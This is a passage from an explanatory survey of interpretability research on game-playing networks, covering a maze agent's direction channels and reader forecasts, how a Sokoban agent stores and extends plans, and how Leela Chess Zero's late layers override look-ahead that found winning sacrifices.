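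Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. At decision squares in training-like mazes, the cheese was to the right in 98 percent of cases where the total was high. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it was to the right in only 33 percent of such cases, and in the rest the way to the corner was to the right. But when the total was high, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time in both settings.

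A researcher who had seen only training mazes could have described channel 73 as either "the path to the cheese leads right" or "go right", because both fit those mazes almost perfectly. Only "go right" still holds when the cheese is somewhere else, and even that description does not predict when the channel will be active in a new maze. The study also does not explain why the channel responds to the path to the corner.

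The study used this account to predict how editing the network would affect the mouse. If the cheese is in the bottom right corner, the mouse rarely needs to go up, so the signal from channel 121 should usually do harm and setting the channel to zero should help. In 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares, this edit raised how often the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. In 15.7 percent of the mazes, the edited network found cheese that the original missed, and in 3.5 percent it missed cheese that the original found. The study correctly predicted the direction of the change but did not predict its size.

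### Forecasts registered in advance

Shortly before publishing their results, the team invited readers to predict them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, under the username TurnTrout, described the network and its training and asked for probabilities. Shard theory, which had inspired the project, holds that training gives an agent several separate influences on its behaviour, each active in different situations. Turner also recorded forecasts of his own later experiments. The table shows some forecasts with at least a partial answer:

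| Forecaster | Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader | In very large mazes, the mouse will find cheese at the top left or bottom right less than a third of the time | 75% | Very low success at the bottom right |
| The same reader | Editing under 10% of activations won't send it to those places even a third of the time | 75% | Roughly 50% success for the top left, 14% for the bottom right |
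| Turner | The first attempt at a top-right vector will work | 30% | It worked |
| Turner | Subtracting the cheese vector will work in at least 7 of 14 related networks | 80% | It worked in 13, though one case was ambiguous |

The team informally estimated the success rates for edits rather than measuring them. The fourteenth network never took a detour to reach cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking behavior for the cheese vector to suppress.

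Five readers estimated the probability that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75 percent of mazes by editing at most 0.1 percent of the activations. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 62 percent. The edit to all 11 channels changed only about 0.03 percent of the activations in its layer and often worked, but the team did not report whether it met the 75 percent standard, so nobody can say which estimate was closest.

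Five readers also predicted whether the network would have a single objective, several goals active in different contexts, or "something weirder". Three thought "something weirder" most likely, one favoured several goals, and one gave a single objective 80 percent probability. Turner and colleagues concluded that the mouse has several context-dependent goals, but the boundary between this answer and "something weirder" was never precise. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later acknowledged that the mouse's goals were richer than the two they had expected.

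Several readers predicted the unedited network's behaviour well. One expected the mouse to head for the top right and to go to the cheese less often when the cheese was farther from the training region. Another gave a 90 percent probability that cheese closer to the corner would attract the mouse more, even after accounting for other distances, and that distance was the strongest predictor in the regression. The same reader gave a 92 percent probability that the number of steps between the cheese and the corner would have a similar effect, but that effect changed sign once the regression included the other distances. These readers had a description of the network and its training but had not examined its activations.

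## Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The maze studies found channels that track the cheese, but did not show how later layers turn its location into a route. Researchers have got further with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The character can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. An early push can therefore make a level unsolvable, even if the effect only shows many moves later.

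### Extra time to think

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so it carries activations from one move to the next. The version that later researchers examined has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times per move. Each channel has one position for every square of the board. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether the network could learn to plan even though nothing in its design simulates the game or compares possible moves.

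The researchers looked for planning in the DRC's behaviour. A planner should cope with new levels, learn from relatively few levels and do better with more time. The DRC solved 99 percent of new levels from the generator it had trained on. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. To test the effect of time, the researchers held the character still for up to ten moves at the start of a level while the network kept running on the unchanged screen. The DRC then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a smaller DRC had failed ten times with its memory wiped at every move. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra time.

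In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points from six of these thinking steps, though performance declined slightly beyond 16. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have that time. The network evidently does something useful during these steps, but its behaviour alone doesn't show what.

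### Reading the plan

Two teams looked for a plan in the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict two things about each square. One was which way the next box to leave the square will be pushed, if any, and the other was from which side the character will next step onto it, if at all. Each probe's input was the 32 activations of one layer at that square. With five possible answers, such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations, and it did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations to the main probes' input barely helped, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

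The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets during the first few moves. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. When the team held the character still for five moves, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels and could read at least 90 percent of box pushes 50 moves before they happened. They left out the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming. In a chess network, researchers have found only a few moves of look-ahead.

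This forecast lists the pushes the agent will make on a particular level, which a saliency map or a coin detector cannot do. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, a shorter paper on the same research, gives the need to predict how networks generalise to novel situations as the reason for studying how they reason. But someone has to run the network on the new level to read its plan, and since Sokoban has no element of chance, they could just as well let the agent play the level in a simulator. Reading the plan becomes more useful when a trial run would be expensive or dangerous, or when someone wants to stop the agent before a bad push.

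### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the character, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The team added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on that route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size. The table shows the success rates for the character's route and for a box's route:

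| Edited layer | Character, probe | Character, random | Box, probe | Box, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result is more impressive than steering every move would be, because the edit specifies only the first step of the long route and the network has to compute the rest. The random edits also succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied greatly between directions. Some of them may have disrupted the plan for the short route, leaving the long one as the only alternative.

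Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves on hard levels from the standard set. A probe has a list of weights p for each direction, and the product p·h measures how strongly the activations h indicate that direction. The team made the smallest change that raises this product to a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

If p = (2, 0), h = (1, 5) and α = 10, then p·h is 2, which is 8 less than α. The formula adds 8/4 × (2, 0) = (4, 0) to h, giving h′ = (5, 5), so p·h′ is 10.

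These edits changed a box's direction as intended 49.3 percent of the time. The researchers noticed that the network tended not to follow edits that would get a box stuck, so they also calculated a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. This score was 82.5 percent. It is not evidence of finer control, because three independent attempts with a 49.3 percent chance each would produce at least one success 87 percent of the time. For the character's moves, the two figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent, although similar probes had redirected the character almost perfectly in Bush and colleagues' levels. Those levels offered a complete alternative route, which most positions in a hard puzzle probably don't have.

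When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed and followed a better one. Predictions based only on the imposed plan would therefore often have been wrong about the rest of the level.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent receives a small penalty for every move, yet it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it does this to gain more time to plan. If so, it should circle mostly at the start of levels, and less when it is given time to think without having to move. Most of the 13,702 cycles they recorded began within the first five moves, and giving the agent six of these thinking steps eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles.

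In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to walk in a cycle, then held it still for as many moves as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the same route as it had without the intervention for 30 moves or more. The researchers also retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a reduced penalty. The retrained agent stood still instead of walking in cycles much of the time, while the total time it spent on both stayed roughly constant.

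The plan also improved about 60 percent faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them. This is weaker evidence, because plans were worse at the start of cycles and so had more room to improve. But the other tests are good evidence that most pacing gives the agent time to plan, and they confirmed predictions about behaviour that would otherwise look like a fault.

### How the network builds a path

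A probe can find a plan without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and then studied the weights between them (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025). This was practical because the network is small. It has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model they use for comparison in their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

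The team calls 59 of the channels path channels. Of these, 20 each represent box pushes in a single direction, 10 represent the character's moves, and 29 combine several directions. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the other 37 channels, 8 mark objects such as targets, 8 pick out the next action, and 21 are channels the team could not label.

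The following invented level has one box (B), one target (T) and a character (P). Walls are marked # and empty floor with a dot:

```
     a b c d e f g
 1   # # # # # # #
 2   # P . . . . #
 3   # . B . . . #
 4   # . . # . . #
 5   # . . # T . #
 6   # # # # # # #
```

The solution is to push the box right twice, from c3 to e3, then walk around it and push it down twice. In simplified form, the network would find this solution as follows.

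The agent begins its plan with path fragments at the box and the target. Filters that take the screen as input activate "box right" at c3 and d3, and "box down" at c3 and c4, because a box at c3 could start in either direction. The filters also work backwards from the target, activating "box down" at e4 because a box pushed down from there would land on the target.

Other filters then extend these fragments. A filter in a convolutional network is also called a kernel, and the researchers call these ones plan-extension kernels. One kind continues a path in a straight line, so "box down" spreads back from e4 to e3, and also forward from c4 to c5. Another kind starts a turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so the network mostly turns where it cannot go straight on. Because each kernel covers only 3 × 3 squares, a path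 grows by one square per layer, but the network has nine layers of computation per move. The forward path from the box soon meets the backward path from the target at e3:

```
     a b c d e f g
 1   # # # # # # #
 2   # P . . . . #
 3   # . → → ↓ . #
 4   # . . # ↓ . #
 5   # . . # T . #
 6   # # # # # # #
```

The path down from the box reaches c5, which has walls below and to the right. Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, from c5 to c4 to c3, which weakens the activations for this dead-end path.

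Finally, "right" and "down" compete at the box's own square. Each direction's channel subtracts from the others, so a small lead quickly grows. Suppose "right" starts at an activation of 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and in each round each loses half of the other's value. They become 0.35 and 0.20, then 0.25 and 0.025, and in the next round "down" falls below zero. In the real network, other inputs keep the winner active.

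Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this by using short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and separate long-term channels for later ones. Only the short-term channels compete. Once the first box has crossed, the second box's direction passes from a long-term channel to a short-term one. Other channels copy the box's path to the squares where the character has to stand, pick out the move at the character's current position, and pass that move to the output. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the conference version of the study, describes the kernels between path channels as part of a learned transition model, which predicts how each action changes the board.

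### Tests of the path channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should play much worse when they cannot remember anything. Taufeeque and colleagues took a chosen set of channels and replaced their stored activations with ones that the network computed from the previous screen alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still compute normally within a move, but kept nothing from earlier ones:

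| Channels without long-term memory | Drop in solve rate | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45% |
| 37 other channels | 10.5% | 69% |

The drops are relative to the original solve rate, not percentage points. In another of the paper's ablations, the agent solved no levels, which the researchers report as a drop of 100 percent. The last column applies the drops to the 76.6 percent of medium levels that the intact network solves without thinking steps.

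The fair comparison is between the two sets of 37 channels, and it strongly suggests that the plan is stored mainly in the path channels. The other channels may still be important. A channel that detects targets, for example, can find them again on every screen, so it loses little when its memory disappears.

The team next edited the channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent changed its action as intended. This worked in 88.1 percent of cases when they edited the box and agent channels together, 86.3 percent with the box channels alone, and only 53.2 percent with the agent channels alone. The researchers say the last figure is lower because agent channels affect the action only when the character is not pushing a box, and they had not excluded cases where it was. This explanation is reasonable, and repeating the test without those cases would show whether it is right.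 As with the best-case score for probes, an edit counted as successful if it could produce any alternative action, so the results do not mean that someone can choose the agent's next move 88 percent of the time.

The account of dead ends also passed a test, though a less convincing one. In 512 levels, the team looked for moments when part of a path lost more than half of its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes, such as competition. Setting the value to zero would have been a cleaner test because, according to the account itself, the kernels would spread a positive value to the adjacent part of the path and strengthen the path there.

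The evidence for competition between paths comes from a constructed level with two equally good routes. When the researchers deleted the weights connecting "box down" and "box right", both routes stayed active.

### A preference for the route that connects first

The path-channel account implies that the network settles on whichever route for a box connects first. The agent usually takes the shortest route because paths grow one square at a time, so short routes normally connect first. Anyone watching the agent would probably conclude instead that it prefers short routes.

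Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two explanations by placing two almost complete routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with the stronger activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Someone who had seen only ordinary play would have wrongly predicted the shorter route in the first case. The test used a single level and an artificial starting state, so it is unclear how often the difference matters in normal play. The account could also be tested without editing the network's memory. Since activation spreads more weakly through turns than along straight lines, the network should sometimes choose a longer, straighter route over a shorter one with many turns.

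The researchers call path activations analogous to a value function because their strength helps decide which route survives. These activations are separate from the value estimate that the network outputs. A year earlier, much the same team had tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans, partly because a probe for each plan's value had failed. The later account could explain that failure, since it describes the value as spread over the squares of a path rather than stored as one number. The training reward penalises every move, but the path activations do not represent a route's length. The agent's tendency to save moves comes from the way paths grow, so it could disappear when a long route has a head start.

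### Larger boards

The training boards measure 10 × 10 squares, including a border of walls. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the part that converts their activations into an action cannot. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced this part with a small probe. The modified agent solved 221 of 486 puzzles within the training size and 64 of 484 puzzles larger in both dimensions. On simple zig-zag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much computing time it had.

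The explanation later came from the path channels. On a 40 × 40 board, activation faded as a path grew, and the path could not get beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues took the weights that carry activations between layers and from one run to the next, and multiplied them by 1.2. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level with a dead end, which it had previously solved only at 20 × 20.

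With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the same 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. An example with invented numbers illustrates why the range of workable factors is so narrow. If a path keeps 80 percent of its strength with each new square, about 4 percent (0.8¹⁵) is left after 15 squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the 80 percent to 96, which leaves 54 percent after 15 squares. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112 percent, so the signal grows with distance until it hits the network's built-in limits, and a weak negative value from a wall may no longer be enough to cancel it.

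This impressive repair counts as understanding by Sharkey and colleagues' standard, because knowing the mechanism helped the researchers achieve a practical goal. It is weaker evidence that the account can forecast behavior, because they already knew that the agent failed on large boards and used the account to find out why. With the account alone, they could have predicted that paths would fade at some distance, since training required only short ones, but not that zig-zags would fail at exactly 16 × 16. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels also worked less well than strengthening the recurrent weights for all channels, so the successful edit relied partly on connections outside the mechanism the account describes.

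### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have "partially" reverse-engineered the network. In one table they call the 21 unlabelled channels "not very useful", but in the main text they say that these channels are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. The labels for the other channels are also approximate. When the team used a simple formula to reproduce each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation with the actual activations was 66 percent for box channels and 51 percent for agent channels. A correlation of 66 percent accounts for less than half of the variance. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because the formula could not represent rejected routes or plans that were still forming.

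The analysis also mostly left out the cell state, a second set of stored activations. Replacing it at the start of every move with its average lowered the solve rate by 21 percent. The agent evidently doesn't need the information in the cell state to solve most levels, but a forecast based only on the path channels could be wrong on the levels where it does.

The account describes the network's route-finding for one box much better than its handling of several. Sometimes the agent pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which can save steps, but the researchers cannot explain when it switches. In some levels, moving the character by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle makes the network choose a different route, even though the change seems irrelevant and the new route is no better. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather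 than in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The researchers have not explained this either.

The detailed analysis covers a single trained network. The researchers are fairly confident that other DRCs trained on Sokoban work the same way, but less sure about other designs and other games. Bush and colleagues' separately trained agent showed the same growth from both ends.

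A demanding test of the explanation would be to write it as a program, run the program on thousands of new levels, and count how often it picks the same route as the network. The team tried to code the network's causal structure explicitly, but reports this among the methods that did not work well.

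## Look-ahead in a chess network and the later layers that override it

The Sokoban agent usually carries out the plan that researchers can read from its activations. A chess network also represents its own future moves, but its last layers sometimes demote a winning move that earlier layers ranked first.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is one of the strongest chess programs. It combines a neural network with a search that tries many possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network's policy, without the search, so the network processes each position once. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether the network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position.

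### Evidence that Leela represents future moves

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. A language model keeps a list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and Leela's network keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the board's 64 squares. It has 15 layers, numbered here from 0 to 14. In each layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. The network computes each move's logit from the activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored on the squares those moves involve.

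They tested this on Lichess puzzles, each of which has one winning move and a known best continuation. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. To focus on positions that require look-ahead, they discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500 of the original 900,000.

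For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations at one square from the changed position into the original and measured the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

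One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), seemed to carry this information back to the first move's landing square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each of which sets how much one square takes in from another. Setting the entry between these two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries together. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

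This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in some positions, but it does not explain how the network computes them. In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) says it was surprisingly easy to find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much about Leela's algorithms. A reader of the post suspected that the network recognises patterns spanning several moves. For example, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 often works when the king is trapped in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, so it would not need to work through the moves that follow.

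The choice of puzzles matters even more for forecasting. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles Leela got wrong because they saw no reason to expect the network to represent the best line of play in them. This makes sense when looking for a mechanism, but the sample can show only how often look-ahead is active when Leela is right, and predicting Leela's moves would require knowing how often Leela is right when look-ahead is active.

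### How far ahead, and in which positions

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low but still better than for a random network.

Look-ahead also depended on the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as happens after a sacrifice. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in the rest. The results of Jenner and colleagues describe sacrifices better than chess in general, because the first two moves landed on the same square in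 83 percent of their puzzles, compared with 47 percent in the collection they started from.

Cruz then examined 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two good moves about equally. Patching the third move's landing square in one line of play often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, although Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. L12H12 also carried information about the best line in some puzzles where Leela did not choose that line, so look-ahead may be active even when Leela gets a puzzle wrong.

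### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the kind of puzzle that the earlier work had excluded. They used the logit lens, a method developed for language models. It feeds the activations from an intermediate layer directly into the part of the network that produces the output. This can work because each layer adds its results to a running total, so the total after layer 8 is in roughly the format that the output stage takes as input.

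Suppose the output depends on only two totals, one for a sacrifice and one for a retreat. After layer 13 they are 3 and 1, so the logit lens shows the sacrifice as the preferred move. The last layer then subtracts 1 from the sacrifice's total and adds 2 to the retreat's. The totals are now 2 and 3, so the network plays the retreat.

Leela's network also rescales its totals within every layer, which makes the method harder to apply. The researchers therefore zeroed everything that later layers would add but kept the rescaling. To check that the resulting moves made sense, they had the policies from different layers play against each other. The ratings were 351 for the input alone, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13, and 2,268 for the full network. The last layer improves Leela's play more than any other, so removing it would not fix the network's mistakes.

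The logit lens shows which move the network would output if its later layers added nothing. In normal play, the intermediate totals never reach the output stage directly, so the lens does not show that the network selected one move and then switched to another.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied the same filters as the earlier study, except that they kept forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the preceding correct moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

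Forgotten puzzles make up about 27 percent of these two sets combined, but both sets contain only puzzles that were hard for the weaker network. In a more general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 percent. The paper's percentages imply that it forgot about 450 (4.5 percent).

In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move is a queen capture on f1 that forces checkmate on the player's next turn. The network instead prefers to retreat the queen to c8:

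| Layer | Capture on f1 | Retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The capture already ranks first after layer 0, which is too early for the look-ahead researchers have found. The network probably favours the move there because it takes a piece and gives check. The jump to 88.3 percent comes in layer 12, which contains L12H12. A simple rule of thumb can therefore rank the correct move first, and a puzzle counts as forgotten even if the correct move ranks first at only one layer.

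Better evidence comes from how late the network drops the correct move. In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have run. Only the final feed-forward step remains, so that step must change the network's choice in these puzzles. In the rest, the correct move loses first place earlier.

### Whether look-ahead had found the answer

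To test whether the network forgets these puzzles because its look-ahead fails, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and found much the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, removing the one L12H12 entry had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095. In 85.9 percent, the effect of patching the third move's landing square exceeded 95 percent of the effects from patching random squares.

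Look-ahead is therefore usually active in forgotten puzzles, but this doesn't establish that it made the correct move rank first. To test this more strictly, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was active and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 entry knocked the move out of first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they removed the head's other entries. A head in the next layer partly acts as a backup, and removing the corresponding entry there as well raised the share to 44.4 percent.

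The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but the network could have solved some of the remaining puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern. There is good evidence that look-ahead found the answer and later layers overrode it in many of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, but not in all of them.

### What "safety" means here

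In the general collection, 57 percent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of solved ones. In the larger set of forgotten puzzles, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one 68.3 percent of the time. Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers contain safety priors, which are learned tendencies to play cautiously that would help in most games but work against the rare winning sacrifice.

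To measure caution, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program whose programmers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand. Let c be one of these scores, such as the safety of the player's own king. If a move m leads from position s to position s′, it changes the score by

Δcₘ = c(s′) − c(s)

A layer's preference for the concept is the average change, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives to each move:

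preference = Σ π(m) Δcₘ

Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.75 to a move that raises king safety by 20 points, and 0.25 to one that lowers it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5.

The researchers calculated each layer's move preferences on 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent's pieces or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats.

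These scores measure safety only in a narrow sense, because they are based on the position immediately after the move. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate can look reckless. The queen retreat in the example looks cautious, but Leela's value function gives the player a 0.3 percent chance of winning after it, compared with 99.8 percent after the capture.

The shift toward caution could also be a side effect of better play. Early layers often choose captures and checks that achieve nothing, so a layer that avoids these mistakes will look more cautious even without a separate preference for safety. The researchers had to intervene on the network to test whether caution causes the forgetting.

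### Steering against caution

For each concept, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which change to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for it. Averaging over many positions and all 64 squares gave a single direction v, which they scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations h at every square to

h′ = h + αLv

where L is the average length of the layer's activation lists and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept.

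With the best setting, the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This setting changed the activations at layer 13 by half the size of a typical activation vector (α = −0.5). On the 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, for an overall solve rate of 92.5 percent. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions worked much less well.

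However, the success of steering does not show why the network forgot these puzzles. The researchers constructed the steering direction to make the output less cautious, and in 98.3 percent of forgotten puzzles the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A general push toward bold moves would therefore recover many of them, whatever caused the original mistake.

The results on the general puzzles strengthen this doubt. Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in which no layer had previously ranked the full solution first. By the paper's percentages, these newly solved puzzles make up about 240 of the 519 gains. In these puzzles, steering was not simply restoring an answer that the late layers had overridden.

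Two further results support the researchers' explanation. They tested whether their concepts worked only because they distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that did this better also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts steered better than this relationship predicted. The researchers also steered at layer 2 to make the network favour attacks on the opponent's king. This recovered forgotten puzzles almost as well, and about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. The earlier layers ranked the correct move much as before, which fits the idea that steering weakens the override.

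Even so, nobody has identified which weights in the last layer demote the winning move, or what they respond to. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not describe how the safety priors work inside the network. One test would be to ablate small parts of the final feed-forward step and see whether the sacrifices return while ordinary play remains unharmed. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

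### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela's policy was trained to imitate the program's search, not to solve puzzles. If the search itself preferred quiet moves in these positions, the network would only be doing what its training asked. During training, the search repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result found so far after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the sum of N over all moves, and c is a setting that controls how much the search explores.

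This lets the search correct a poor initial guess. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits, 90 to a quiet move and 10 to a sacrifice. The quiet move has P = 0.4 and Q = −0.5, which gives it a score of −0.41. The sacrifice has P = 0.05 and Q = 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.99, so the search explores the sacrifice next. As this continues, the sacrifice gets most of the visits. Each move's share of the visits then becomes the policy's training target.

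Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. On average, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits, and was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. The search succeeds because Leela's value function usually rates the position as winning once the correct move has been played. Its average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6 percent before the move to 75.6 percent after it.

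If these positions had appeared in training, the target would therefore have favoured the correct move, but they probably never appeared. Like displaced coins in CoinRun, positions this rare have little effect on training, so a cautious tendency that usually helps can persist even where it is wrong.

The full program also corrects many of the network's mistakes. With enough search, it finds the moves that the network's later layers override, although it needs more search than if it started from the probabilities at layer 13. A correct prediction about the network alone may therefore be wrong about the program that people play against.

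### A true account of look-ahead and a wrong forecast

In many forgotten puzzles, Leela's middle layers work out a winning line, but Leela does not play it. A correct account of look-ahead is therefore not enough to predict the move, because it leaves out how the last layers weigh the result of look-ahead against everything else that affects the choice. Jenner had raised a related possibility, that the network might examine one promising line, evaluate it as bad and fall back on a "safe" alternative. Forgotten puzzles differ from that case because the line is good.

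Accounting for the network's preference for safe moves suggests a more accurate forecast. Without search, the network will be most likely to miss a win that starts with a sacrifice when a quiet alternative is available. But a chess player could make much the same forecast after looking through a list of Leela's mistakes. The internal evidence is useful as an explanation only if it predicts which new puzzles the network will forget more accurately than knowing which solutions involve sacrifices does.

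### A similar gap in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, found a related gap between what a network represents and how it plays. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models (up to 1.5 billion parameters) to play tic-tac-toe, then showed them boards that could never occur in a real game. Probes perfectly distinguished these boards from legal ones at every layer tested, but the models still responded with ordinary moves.

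This differs from overriding a correct answer. The models' training did not favour treating impossible boards differently. Probes could recognise such boards before reinforcement learning began, so the information was available, but nothing suggests that the models used it to compute a better response and then overrode that response.

As in Leela, the late layers of the tic-tac-toe models strongly influence the move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the model's activations from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Copying activations at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change the moves. But concepts such as having to block the opponent remained weakly represented, and probes detected them no better after reinforcement learning than before.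 These models may therefore play badly because they never compute the right move, whereas Leela sometimes ranks it first until the final step.

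## A key-collecting agent with several goals

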